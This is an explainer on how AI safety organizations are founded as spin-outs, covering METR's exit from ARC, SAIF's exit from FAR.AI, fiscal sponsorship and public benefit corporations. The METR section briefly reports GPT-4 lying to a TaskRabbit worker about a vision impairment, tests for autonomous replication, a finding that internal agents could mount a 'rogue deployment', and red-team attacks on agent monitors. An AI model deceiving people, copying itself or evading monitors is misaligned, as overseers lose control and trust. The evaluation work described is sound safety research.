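# Spin-outs as a founding route for AI safety organizations

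## What a spin-out is and how one begins

A spin-out is a new organization whose founders, project or assets come from an existing one, called its parent. The term comes from business, where engineers have long left one firm to start another. It also fits a good part of AI safety, the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Research nonprofits, policy institutes, groups that test AI models for dangerous abilities and at least one of the largest AI companies began inside another organization or with people who had just left one.

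Business writers define "spin-out" differently. *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004), a study of disk drive makers between 1977 and 1997, uses it to mean "entrepreneurial ventures of ex-employees", which excludes a unit that the parent decides to release. Others call a released unit a spin-off and reserve "spin-out" for ventures started by employees who leave on their own initiative. People in AI safety use the word more loosely. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, used the title *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) to announce the release of a project that it had housed since 2023 and had always intended to release. The broader sense, which covers both cases, suits the field better because planned releases and walkouts both raise questions about people, money and reputation, even if the answers differ a lot.

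Some organizations are started by founders with no shared institutional past. Suppose a software engineer quits a bank and sets up an AI safety charity with a lawyer from an online forum. Both have former employers, but neither employer supplied the project, the money, the name or the introduction, so the charity has no parent. A funder has to judge two strangers by their CVs and their plan, but nobody else can claim a share of what they build. The line between spin-outs and other new organizations is blurry, because almost every founder has worked somewhere. A reasonable test is whether the earlier institution supplied something the new one needed in order to start.

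### Four starting points

A nonprofit may house a project that later leaves. METR, which measures what AI models can do, started in 2022 as the evaluation team of a research nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. A housed project can take more with it than any other kind of spin-out. The staff already work together and can move as a team. Funders can redirect unspent grants, partners can sign contracts with the new organization, and people in the field may already know the project's name (though METR dropped its old one, ARC Evals). But most of this usually belongs to the parent until the parent agrees to hand it over.

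People who resign from an AI company need no such agreement, but they usually take only their skills, contacts and reputation. The employer keeps the code, data, unreleased models and computing budget, and confidentiality agreements may cover some of what they know. Funders have no running project to inspect, so they have to judge the people and the idea. The founders of Sampura Research, a nonprofit that works on combining human and AI judgment to check how AI systems behave, left Google DeepMind. According to *Sampura Research*, they started with an $11 million grant, part of it still a pledge, from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

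A research group can also leave a university, as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) did in 2021 when it separated from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Academics publish under their own names and collaborate across institutions, so a departing group can generally keep its research agenda, publication record and network. It gives up its university affiliation, and members who hold university posts may need permission to take part. Leaving also frees the group from the university's administration, an advantage GovAI cited in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*.

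The loosest tie is a research cohort, a group of people who go through a fellowship or an informal research project together. One example is MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. The founder of Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how AI models develop during training, was in its winter 2022–23 cohort, according to the profile *Jesse Hoogland* on the MATS website. A cohort has no staff contracts or grants to pass on, but it offers possible co-founders who have seen one another work and mentors who can vouch for them to a funder. A fellowship normally has no claim on what its members later build, so there is little to divide afterwards.

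Some organizations have more than one of these origins. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI before the Alignment Research Center, so a funder in 2023 could look to two earlier employers for evidence about her. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation organization Apollo Research, was in the same MATS cohort as Hoogland. Apollo was then hosted by another charity before it became a company.

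### Charitable status and fiscal sponsorship

Much of the philanthropic money in AI safety is American, so US tax law shapes how many of these organizations start. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, grants charities 501(c)(3) status, named after a section of the tax code. Under the IRS's *Exemption requirements*, a 501(c)(3) organization must exist exclusively for charitable, scientific, educational or similar purposes, and none of its earnings may go to private shareholders or individuals. It may not take part in election campaigns, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work. In return, it is exempt from federal income tax, and donors can deduct their gifts.

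The main consequence for founders is that nobody owns a charity. They can draw a salary, but they cannot hold shares in it, sell it or pay themselves its surplus. The same rule applies to a parent organization that is a charity. It can transfer a project to another charity fairly freely, but it cannot simply give a valuable project to a company that the project's leaders own.

The IRS divides charities into public charities and private foundations. According to the IRS's *Life cycle of a public charity/private foundation*, a public charity typically raises money from many sources, while a private foundation is usually funded by one family or company and mostly makes grants to others. A research nonprofit would normally want to be a public charity, and several of its funders may be private foundations.

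Getting tax-exempt status takes time. In early 2026 the IRS was issuing 80 percent of its decisions on the full application, Form 1023, within 191 days, and it had not yet assigned for review applications that arrived after September 8, 2025. It issued 80 percent of decisions on a short form for small organizations within 22 days, but a team that expects a seven-figure grant can't use that form and may have salaries to pay next month. New nonprofits often turn to a fiscal sponsor at this stage, according to *The Role of Fiscal Sponsors*, the Gund Foundation's guide for grant applicants.

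A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives money for a project that has no charitable status of its own. In many cases, it also employs the project's staff. Lawyers identify several models of sponsorship by letter, of which A and C are common.

In Model A, or comprehensive sponsorship, the project has no separate legal existence. Its workers are the sponsor's employees or volunteers, and its money belongs to the sponsor. Adler & Colvin's *What Is Fiscal Sponsorship* (2012), from the law firm behind the lettered models, says "The project becomes the sponsor's". The usual fee is 10 to 15 percent of donations, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025), a guide for small nonprofits. A project that raises $1 million would pay $100,000 to $150,000 for payroll, accounting, compliance and the use of the sponsor's status. The sponsor's board makes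 the final decisions about what the project does, and the project's money may also be at risk if the sponsor runs into financial trouble. Sponsors have a reason to keep this control, because a sponsor that fails to supervise a project can lose its own charitable status if the project spends money on non-charitable purposes.

In Model C, the project is a separate organization, registered or not, and the sponsor passes donations on to it as grants. The project hires its own people and carries its own legal risks. The sponsor must still make sure the money serves charitable purposes, and may insist on reimbursing expenses instead of paying in advance. It charges lower fees, 4 to 9 percent, and provides less help.

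The choice of model matters most when a project leaves its sponsor. Once a Model C project has its own 501(c)(3) status, it can ask donors to pay it directly, and not much else has to change. A Model A project needs new employment contracts, a transfer of its remaining grant money, and new agreements with landlords, insurers and partners. Northeastern University School of Law lists difficulty in leaving among the risks of sponsorship. It advises projects to settle the exit terms, including a timeline and the transfer of assets, in the original agreement, but founders in a hurry to hire their first employee may put this off.

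### The public benefit corporation

Some spin-outs want investors, but a charity cannot offer them shares. These spin-outs can instead form a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that can issue shares and whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, is a PBC.

Delaware, where a large share of big US companies incorporate, has had a PBC statute since 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the company must name at least one specific public benefit in its founding certificate. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. At least every two years, the company must report to its shareholders on how well it has promoted that benefit. It does not have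 to publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

Enforcement of the balancing duty is weak. Only shareholders can sue over it, and together they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help. PBC status has also become easier to drop. Since 2020, a company no longer needs a supermajority of shareholders to convert into a PBC or out of one (Cooley, *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction*, 2026).

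The PBC form does give directors some discretion to weigh other things against price when they sell control of a company. On July 29, 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery issued the first written decision on what PBC directors owe shareholders in such a sale, according to Cooley, a law firm that advises companies on these transactions. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, had run short of cash. Two of its lenders offered a rescue that let them convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with a valuation of $15.50 in 2021, and so raise their stake from about 25 percent to about 85 percent. Other shareholders sued the directors who had approved the deal, arguing that they had not searched hard enough for a better one. Directors of an ordinary corporation who sell control must try to get the best price reasonably available, a rule named after an earlier case, *Revlon*.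 The court held that this rule does not apply to PBC directors, because the statute requires them to balance price against other things. It dismissed the suit but left open whether some modified form of close review might still apply.

The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may turn down the highest bidder to protect the mission, provided they inform themselves properly and have no personal stake in the decision, but very little forces them to do so. How closely a spin-out formed as a PBC keeps to its founding purpose depends mainly on its directors and shareholders.

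Delaware law bars a nonprofit nonstock corporation, the usual form of a Delaware charity, from merging with a PBC. A charity that wants to turn its work into a company has to do so another way, such as by selling or licensing its assets to a new firm.

### A new body that stays close to its parent

Sometimes a parent organization founds a new one and keeps control of it. On June 2, 2026, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, announced the Frontier Security Institute (FSI) in *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). The institute works in Washington as an intermediary between the companies that train the most capable AI models and the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. Its first subjects include how to protect advanced models from theft and how military users should test them.

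CAIS recruited the institute's leaders from outside. The executive director, Isaac "Ike" Harris, served 23 years in the US Navy and later advised the Secretary of Defense on China and technology security. The chief operating officer, Jeremy Pelter, is a former acting Secretary of Commerce, and the research director, Aaron Frank, came from the research organization RAND. In a spin-out, people usually leave the parent and its money stays behind, but here CAIS supplied the money and the mission. The new leaders brought credibility with defense officials that an AI safety nonprofit would have trouble gaining by itself.

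It is unclear how separate the Frontier Security Institute (FSI) is from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). CAIS called FSI a "new" organization but also "Frontier Security Institute at CAIS", and CAIS's executive director, Dan Hendrycks, said that the institute "extends our mission". A press release that summer naming FSI's first 14 fellows described the institute in one sentence as both "at the Center for AI Safety" and "an independent organization". In *The Team*, a page from an undated preview of its website, FSI calls itself an "independently governed affiliate" of CAIS, which funds it.

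In *Frequently asked questions*, another page of the preview site, the institute gives a practical motive for stressing its independence. It wants its analysis to reach government "without being mistaken for advocacy", and it wants AI companies to be able to stand behind its findings. That is a fair reason to want some distance from a parent that does advocacy, but it is also a reason not to rely on the institute's own account of that distance. A separate director and separate editorial standards are some evidence of independence, but an organization that relies on its parent for money can lose its freedom, or close, if the parent changes its mind. "Affiliate" seems the right word for now. Substantial funding from elsewhere would be the clearest sign that FSI had become a spin-out in the full sense.

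### What to ask of each case

Most accounts of AI safety spin-outs come from the people who took part, usually in an announcement on the day. Founders and parents both gain from describing a separation as friendly and long planned, and they may need each other's goodwill afterwards. Specific questions help to get past the tone:

- Who moved? A whole team that changes employer together keeps working habits that a single founder has to build again from nothing.
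- Whose reputation counted? It may have been the parent's, the founder's own, or that of a mentor who made an introduction.
- Who paid, and why? A funder may back a new organization because of what its founders or parent did before, which is funder trust in the sense that matters here, or because it likes the plan and would have backed anyone competent to carry it out.
- What did the two sides have to divide? Grants, contracts, staff, a name and research results are all candidates, and in some cases there was nothing at all.
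- What happened to the parent? It may have lost its best-known project or its most senior people, or been glad to see a side activity find a home of its own.

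## METR and the Alignment Research Center

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, tests advanced AI models to find out whether they could cause catastrophic harm. It spent its first year and a half within the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that had previously concentrated on mathematical theory. METR now has several times as many staff as ARC.

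### A testing project inside a theory group

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in April 2021 to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He wanted methods that would keep working however powerful the systems became. ARC's main question was how to train a model to report honestly what it believes, even when nobody can check the answer. In early 2022 it had two research staff, according to the center's *ARC is hiring*.

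Beth Barnes came to ARC from OpenAI that summer with a more practical question about how close existing language models were to being dangerous. In July she published *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)* (Barnes, 2022), seeking 3 to 10 contractors to join the three or four contractors and interns she already had. Their job was a bit like running a text adventure game. The model tried to earn money and copy itself, and the contractor simulated the world it was acting in.

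In September Barnes advertised for a researcher and a software engineer. She warned applicants that she had only a few months' experience as a manager and that the team expected to "pivot a lot". She ran the project and reported to Christiano. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also advised it. In the same advert, the Alignment Research Center described the project as "mostly siloed" from its other work. The team soon took the name ARC Evals, and in 2023 it still called itself "largely siloed" on its home page.

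Because ARC was already a charity, it could take donations and hire people for the team at once. It could also sponsor foreign staff for the H-1B, a US visa for skilled workers, without entering the lottery that most employers face. The team had desks at Constellation, a shared office in downtown Berkeley. Christiano also supervised the team's research, which a fiscal sponsor rarely does. His supervision probably helped the team more than the other support did, since he knew the field's open problems and had worked at one of the companies whose models Barnes wanted to test.

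### Testing GPT-4 and Claude

ARC Evals focused on a danger it called autonomous replication, in which a model could keep itself running on a cloud server, acquire money and computing power, and use them to run more copies of itself. If the model could also resist shutdown, there would be no obvious limit to the damage it could do.

According to the ARC Evals home page, researchers tested a model by running it in a loop that repeatedly prompted it for its next action. The model could run code on a remote server, control a web browser and reason in writing. The researchers gave it a task, such as installing the best available open-source language model on the server. If the action it proposed was safe and legal, they carried it out and showed the model the result. If the action might do harm, they simulated the result. For example, an email went to one of the researchers, who replied in the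 recipient's place. When the model got stuck, the researchers made small changes to its instructions to see whether it could succeed.

In early 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic let the team test versions of GPT-4 and Claude before release. In a test that became famous, GPT-4 worked under a researcher's supervision and used the odd-job website TaskRabbit to hire a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 falsely replied that it had a vision impairment. The team still concluded that neither model seemed capable of replicating on its own.

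The tests had serious gaps, which METR described in 2024. The team could not fine-tune GPT-4, meaning train it further on the test tasks, and fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses. It never had access to the version OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems. A nondisclosure agreement covered all the work, so the team had no independent right to share its findings. Neither company had formally agreed to consider the results when deciding whether to release its model.

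One piece of later evidence supports the negative result. Before GPT-4 came out, the team forecast how quickly the public would get more out of the model than the team's own testers had. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a research podcast interview, Barnes told Filan that the public's gains were at the low end of that forecast. Barnes was judging her own team's work, but a big success by outsiders would have been hard to hide.

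Barnes had also wanted from the start to give AI companies something to commit to. Her September 2022 advert gave the example of a company committing to stop training larger models at a certain level of capability until it reached a certain level of alignment. From late 2022 she developed the idea with Christiano and Hjalmar Wijk, a colleague who later worked at METR. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a commitment, which it called a "responsible scaling policy", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own versions. Barnes told Filan that Anthropic had done some of the thinking independently, but that the central idea, a red line beyond which a company would not scale up, came mostly from ARC Evals.

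ARC's founder therefore had a part in METR's best-known contribution to policy, and METR continued that work after it left ARC. By 2024 the work took up only about a tenth of METR's effort, and Chris Painter did most of it.

### Why theory and evaluation fitted badly

According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced on September 19, 2023 that it planned to leave ARC, and it became METR on December 4. METR called its time at ARC an "incubation period", which suggests that neither side expected the arrangement to last. The separation between the teams is documented from the project's first months. The rest of the explanation is inferred from how the two teams hired and worked.

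METR and the Alignment Research Center needed different kinds of people. In 2023 the center's theory team consisted of Christiano and two other permanent researchers, Mark Xu and Jacob Hilton, plus up to three temporary members. Candidates took a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles. *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* compares the work to academic research in pure mathematics. Researchers mostly worked alone and checked in with an adviser, perhaps twice a week.

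In *Engineering Lead*, an early job advert, METR was looking for someone to run software that could set a hundred AI agents to work at once in isolated virtual machines. The ideal candidate was a generalist who could build tools fast and might have founded a company. The whole organization met for five minutes every morning. A director who is good at judging proofs may have little to offer a team like that, and vice versa.

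Dealing with AI companies made the mismatch worse. A theorist can study neural networks without anyone's permission, but an evaluator needs access to unreleased models and must then keep the companies' secrets, protect them from theft and avoid any appearance of favoritism. METR has since had to build its own security. In August 2026 it reported that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Three theorists would have gained little by taking on such duties. A botched test could also have hurt them, because OpenAI had credited the GPT-4 work to "the Alignment Research Center" and few outsiders would have known about the silo.

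Christiano's time was probably a constraint too. He led a theory team with few other senior people and also managed Barnes, whose project was growing faster.

One argument for staying together was that ARC's theorists might have helped design better tests. In 2022, Barnes expected the project to move from testing what models can do to testing their alignment, including whether they deceive people, and the theorists were working on a version of the same problem. But the silo had already limited that kind of exchange, and METR and ARC continued to share an office after the split, so people could still talk.

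Some of METR's hiring materials still referred to ARC after the two separated. METR's vacancies appeared on ARC's hiring board under the heading "ARC Evals (Now METR)", as ARC Evals' *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus* shows. A general application form from METR still offered help with visas on the ground that ARC is a nonprofit, even after someone had updated the form to mention Amazon's 2025 safety framework. By then the visa line was most likely an oversight.

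### Who moved, and who joined later

When METR split from ARC, Barnes's team went with it and the theory team stayed. The people who first ran METR brought more experience from OpenAI than from ARC, which had mainly given Barnes a place to hire. At OpenAI, Barnes had worked on AI safety through debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Daniel Ziegler, the research lead, had helped build GPT-3's infrastructure and had worked on early systems for training models from human feedback. Ted Suzman, the head of engineering, led a team of three and had instead worked on consumer apps and tools for political organizing.

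In April 2024 Barnes left the top job to become head of research, and Emma Abele took over as executive director. By 2026 Barnes was chief executive and Painter was president. In November 2026 METR listed 25 technical and 7 operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy staff.

Experienced AI safety researchers are scarce, so a new organization that grows by hiring them may only be moving them from other useful work. Barnes wrote in a public forum exchange that only two or three of METR's employees had worked full time in technical AI safety before joining. She said she tracked this when hiring because she did not want to pull people away from good work elsewhere.

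Another participant disagreed. This critic recognized about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years, and named 14 of them. Among the 14 were Ajeya Cotra, who had worked on AI at Open Philanthropy since at least 2018; Lawrence Chan, who had been at Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley; and Daniel Filan, who had interviewed Barnes in 2024 before joining METR.

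Barnes answered that she had meant full-time technical jobs. By that standard she ruled out most of the names, because some people had come straight from university and others had worked in grantmaking or policy. She accepted a few, counting herself as a borderline case, and added David Rein, whom the critic had missed, as the clearest example. She also admitted that she had at first overstated the claim.

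Most of the disagreement is about which skills are scarce. METR hired few experienced technical researchers, so it did little to worsen any shortage of them. Several people in the exchange thought that managers, founders and good communicators were at least as scarce, and METR had hired quite a few such people who would probably have worked on AI safety anyway. One participant ranked METR and Apollo Research just behind the AI companies as destinations for such people, and another pointed out that the UK government's AI Security Institute was much larger than either.

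In a comparison with Anthropic, Barnes named from memory 30 people there who had spent years on technical safety work before joining, including Ziegler, METR's former research lead. She wrote in an undated post in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff, and that its fundraising limits its recruiting because those companies pay so much. METR, a nonprofit, has lost people to the companies it evaluates.

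### Mistaken for an official auditor

METR's reputation rested heavily on its tests of GPT-4 and Claude. In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices on the blog AI Lab Watch, wrote in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. Many people in AI safety, he wrote, believed instead that METR had ongoing relationships with AI companies that gave it access to models before release.

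Barnes replied that METR had never meant to claim it had audited anything, and that the tests were "informal pilots of what an audit might involve". Its priority was to develop good methods that governments, companies or other evaluators could use. METR might carry out formal evaluations itself one day if companies gave it enough access and it could hire for the work without neglecting the science.

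Barnes told Filan that she was puzzled by how much confusion there had been, but METR had contributed to it. In its job adverts, it listed "pre-release evaluations" among its highlights and accurately said that it had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. A reader who did not know about the nondisclosure agreement or the limited access could easily assume there was a standing arrangement. Being taken for an official body probably helps a young organization recruit and raise money, so it may be slow to notice the mistake.

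The companies had reasons for limiting evaluators' access. Anthropic had said that working with METR took a lot of engineering support. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post, who seemed to have been involved, said that Anthropic was rebuilding its systems at the time, which made it hard to keep a model running for outside testers. The commenter added that both organizations kept changing their contact people. Another commenter reported hearing from someone at an AI company that external evaluators were slow and worse than the company's own staff at finding what its models could do.

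METR now has much better access. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, along with unpublished information about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR employees have also spent weeks attacking the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. This work is much closer to auditing than anything METR did in 2023, though METR still depends on the companies for access.

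The old name has also caused confusion for the parent. In *Researcher*, a job advert current in 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still tells applicants that it is "not to be confused with METR". OpenAI's report on GPT-4 names ARC for work that METR's people did. The new name quickly solved the problem for METR, since anyone who hears of METR today is unlikely to think of theorists.

### Where the money came from

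Before the split, donors could support the project separately from ARC's theory work. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, recommended a $220,000 grant after studying the project's strategy and record, according to Giving What We Can's page *ARC Evals*. Longview thought the project had one of the most promising and direct ways of influencing AI governance. In July 2023, the project could have used millions of dollars more over the following 18 months.

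METR's first very large sum came in October 2024, ten months after it became independent. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the nonprofit TED, raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint effort by METR and RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The initiative's backers include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, who are not mainly AI safety funders.

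In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in additional commitments, raised within six months. Its supporters by then included the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute. METR gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's rules on AI. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder and Karnofsky's old organization, does not appear on METR's published list of supporters, though that list is incomplete.

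ARC was not rich. Open Philanthropy gave it $265,000 in March 2022, and after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, ARC said it would return a $1.25 million grant from the FTX foundation. But ARC could pass on a record of testing the most advanced models of the day, and Longview was already judging the project by that record when it considered funding in 2023. By the time of the Audacious grant, METR could also point to work under its own name, including tests of OpenAI's o1-preview model. It seems likely that ARC's name helped the team get its first access to models, and that the team's work with that access attracted the larger donors. The Audacious grant, which came from TED's donors, would have been harder to explain if the testing project had still been part of a theory group.

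### Independence from AI companies

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its *Why donate?* says that METR also cannot take gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

The rule about employees used to be looser. In her undated post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from people at AI companies as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The current ban costs METR donations, since well-paid people who worry about AI and understand its work are the people a fundraiser would approach. But it also prevents a situation that the old rule allowed in principle, in which almost half of METR's budget came from people whose pay and shares depended on the companies it assessed.

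METR does accept free use of the companies' models, in amounts it describes as significant, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes named this among METR's "conflicting incentives". A company that disliked a report could cut off the free access or stop answering emails. More donations can pay for ordinary access, but METR can't get access to an unreleased model unless the company agrees.

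METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing any remaining ones in the relevant assessment. Disclosure is useful, but readers must still decide how much a conflict matters. Many of METR's possible conflicts come from personal histories, so funding rules cannot remove them. Barnes, for example, left OpenAI with shares, which she later sold, and an exit agreement that limited criticism of the company.

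Soon after METR split from ARC, a forum critic argued that it was not independent of Anthropic. Anthropic had promised to have an independent organization evaluate its models, and METR looked like the obvious candidate. But Karnofsky, who had advised the project at ARC, was married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and the sister of its chief executive. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky had co-founded and helped to run, had apparently recommended about $1.5 million for ARC in 2022. Another participant agreed that METR did not count as independent, but could think of no better-placed organization.

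The criticism has some merit, since most people would object if an adviser to a financial auditor were married to a founder of the company under audit, even if the adviser did not work on the accounts. Barnes described the early tests as informal pilots, which makes the problem smaller because nobody should have been relying on them as an independent check. METR has a larger role today, so it is more important that such ties have ended or are disclosed.

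Leaving ARC helped in one respect, because METR could now write its own rules about money and answer to its own board. METR's published work is also some evidence of its independence. In 2026 METR reported that its attacks on the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI had exposed new vulnerabilities at both companies. An evaluator beholden to a company would have been unlikely to publish that, though both companies chose to let METR examine their systems.

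### ARC after the split

ARC went back to being a theory group and stayed small. It paused hiring in January 2024, a month after METR's departure, and expected to resume in the second half of the year. In April 2024 Christiano left to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Department of Commerce. ARC's 2026 job advert lists five permanent staff, two more than the theory team had in 2023. Most of them started as visiting researchers, on appointments that typically last about ten weeks.

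Apart from the timing, there is little evidence that the split hurt ARC. The theory team was tiny before METR left, and METR did not take its researchers. Losing Christiano to the government surely hurt it more. Hiring was also bound to be slow, because ARC wanted people with strong mathematical training and tried most of them out for weeks before offering a permanent job. Economists have measured how parent companies in other industries fare when employees leave to start something new, but with three to five researchers at ARC, there is very little to measure.

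In 2026 Christiano came back as executive director, with Hilton as vice president of research. ARC is now trying to explain neural networks well enough to predict how they will behave in new situations, and then to use those predictions to train safer models. Christiano thinks the AI safety community undervalues this kind of research. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent, and considers that good odds given how much success would reduce the danger. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. He plans to expand the team quickly and automate as much of its work as possible.

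Christiano still sees evaluations as important for persuading people to act and as a possible basis for regulation. But he worries that if tests reveal a misaligned model, developers may have no good way to fix it, and ARC's research is meant to provide one.

The split clearly served METR. It raised sums that would have overwhelmed a small theory institute, set its own rules on conflicts of interest and built a staff of engineers that ARC had no reason to employ. The benefit to ARC is harder to see. It is mostly that ARC's researchers did not have to spend time on contracts with AI companies, Senate testimony or security breaches. In exchange, ARC gave up a project that donors found easier to understand than its own research, and perhaps some income and attention. Whether that was a good trade depends a lot on whether Christiano's 10 percent bet succeeds. If it does, a few years of uninterrupted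 theoretical work will have been worth more than a share in METR's success.

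## The Safe AI Forum and FAR.AI: ending a fiscal sponsorship

The Safe AI Forum (SAIF) runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings where scientists from around the world discuss extreme risks from AI. SAIF began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that acted as its fiscal sponsor, and was an independent charity by May 2025. The separation was planned and apparently friendly, which makes it a useful baseline for comparison with harder cases.

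### A planned exit

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped FAR.AI develop the first dialogue, in Oxford, and then founded SAIF, according to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Heide had studied Chinese AI policy at GovAI, according to his FAR.AI profile, *Fynn Heide*. This background suited a series whose next meetings included one in Beijing. The founders therefore brought much of the expertise, while FAR.AI provided a legal home and advice on building an organization.

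SAIF got its own 501(c)(3) status before the two teams started transferring its activities from FAR.AI. FAR.AI announced on May 1, 2025, in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, that the transfer was complete. Elsewhere it dates the spin-out to the second half of 2024. Both dates could be right if the transfer began in 2024 and ended in 2025, since a project can be legally independent for months while its former sponsor still pays its expenses.

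Ending the sponsorship doesn't seem to have hurt FAR.AI, which secured more than $30 million in funding commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. SAIF also received support from FAR.AI's circle of funders. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum — Operating Expenses*, an entry in an online collection of grant records, lists two Open Philanthropy grants to SAIF totaling $1,167,513.

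Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, joined SAIF's board "in a personal capacity", which FAR.AI said was for continuity and strategic guidance. Gleave knew why SAIF had made its early decisions and could help if a contract or payment went missing during the transfer. His presence also showed funders that the former sponsor still trusted the team, which helps an organization with a short record of its own.

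The drawback is that Gleave now has duties to two organizations with overlapping missions. They may compete for the same grant or employee, or disagree about money left over from the sponsorship. "Personal capacity" means that FAR.AI doesn't tell him how to vote, but he still runs FAR.AI and has an interest in how it fares. He can leave the room when such a subject comes up, though that works less well if the board is small or if he knows the most about the subject.

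For SAIF this looks like a good tradeoff, at least for the first few years. SAIF doesn't inspect FAR.AI's work, so a tie between them does less damage than one between an evaluator and an AI company would. A fixed term would help, because continuity matters less each year while the conflict of interest stays just as strong.

### The steps of leaving

Other AI safety groups, including Epoch AI, have left sponsors, but the best-documented exits are from Effective Ventures (EV). EV was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that sponsored about a dozen projects linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In late 2023 it decided to release them all. Its British charity, EV UK, publishes audited accounts that give figures for several of the steps in leaving.

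Before a project can leave a Model A sponsorship, in which the sponsor employs the staff and owns the money, it needs a legal entity to move into. In the US, the founders register a nonprofit corporation with a state, adopt bylaws and appoint a board, which can take only days or weeks. They need a board early because someone must have the authority to open a bank account, hire a director and sign the agreement with the sponsor. This first board can be temporary. The charity that 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, set up for its exit from EV registered on March 7, 2025, and all three trustees listed in Open Charities' *80,000 Hours Foundation* joined after that date.

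The corporation can then apply for 501(c)(3) status, and in early 2026 approval could take more than six months. If it applies within 27 months of its formation, approval is normally retroactive to the day it was formed. However, few foundations will pay out a large grant before approval, and a sponsor will usually want to see the approval letter before it transfers charitable money.

In Britain, a charity can also exist without getting the full tax benefits. The Charity Commission registers charities in England and Wales, but the tax authority, HMRC, decides separately whether they can use Gift Aid, which adds 25 pence of reclaimed tax to each pound that a UK taxpayer gives. In spring 2026, a year after the exit, the Charity Commission's *Governance 80,000 Hours Foundation* still listed the new charity as "Not recognised by HMRC for gift aid".

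While it waits for tax-exempt status, the new organization can open its bank account, buy insurance and register as an employer. A US employer generally has to register for payroll taxes in each state where its staff work, so a remote team of eight might need several registrations. The new organization also needs health insurance that starts the day the sponsor's coverage ends.

The staff then change employers. In the US, they resign or the sponsor ends their jobs, and the new organization hires them, ideally with the same pay and credit for unused leave. Under British law, employees often transfer automatically, on their existing terms, when an activity moves from one employer to another. Either way, someone has to tell the staff what will happen to their pensions.

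Moving employees on visas is harder. An H-1B visa covers work for a named employer, so the new organization must file its own petition for each holder. A worker who already has the visa can usually start once the government has received that petition. But if the sponsor is exempt from the visa lottery, as ARC was, the exemption doesn't pass to the new charity, which must show that it qualifies too. If it doesn't qualify, an employee who never went through the lottery may be unable to move. In Britain, the new employer needs its own license to sponsor foreign workers.

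A funder who supported SAIF through FAR.AI would have made a grant to FAR.AI, restricted to SAIF's work. To transfer any unspent money, the sponsor typically asks for the funder's consent and then makes a grant to the new charity on the same conditions. In the year to June 2025, EV UK granted £4.9 million to the new British charity of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate, and about £306,000 to Non-Trivial, which runs a fellowship for teenagers, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025). The money can move later than the staff. Three months after 80,000 Hours left, EV UK still held about £995,000 in that project's fund.

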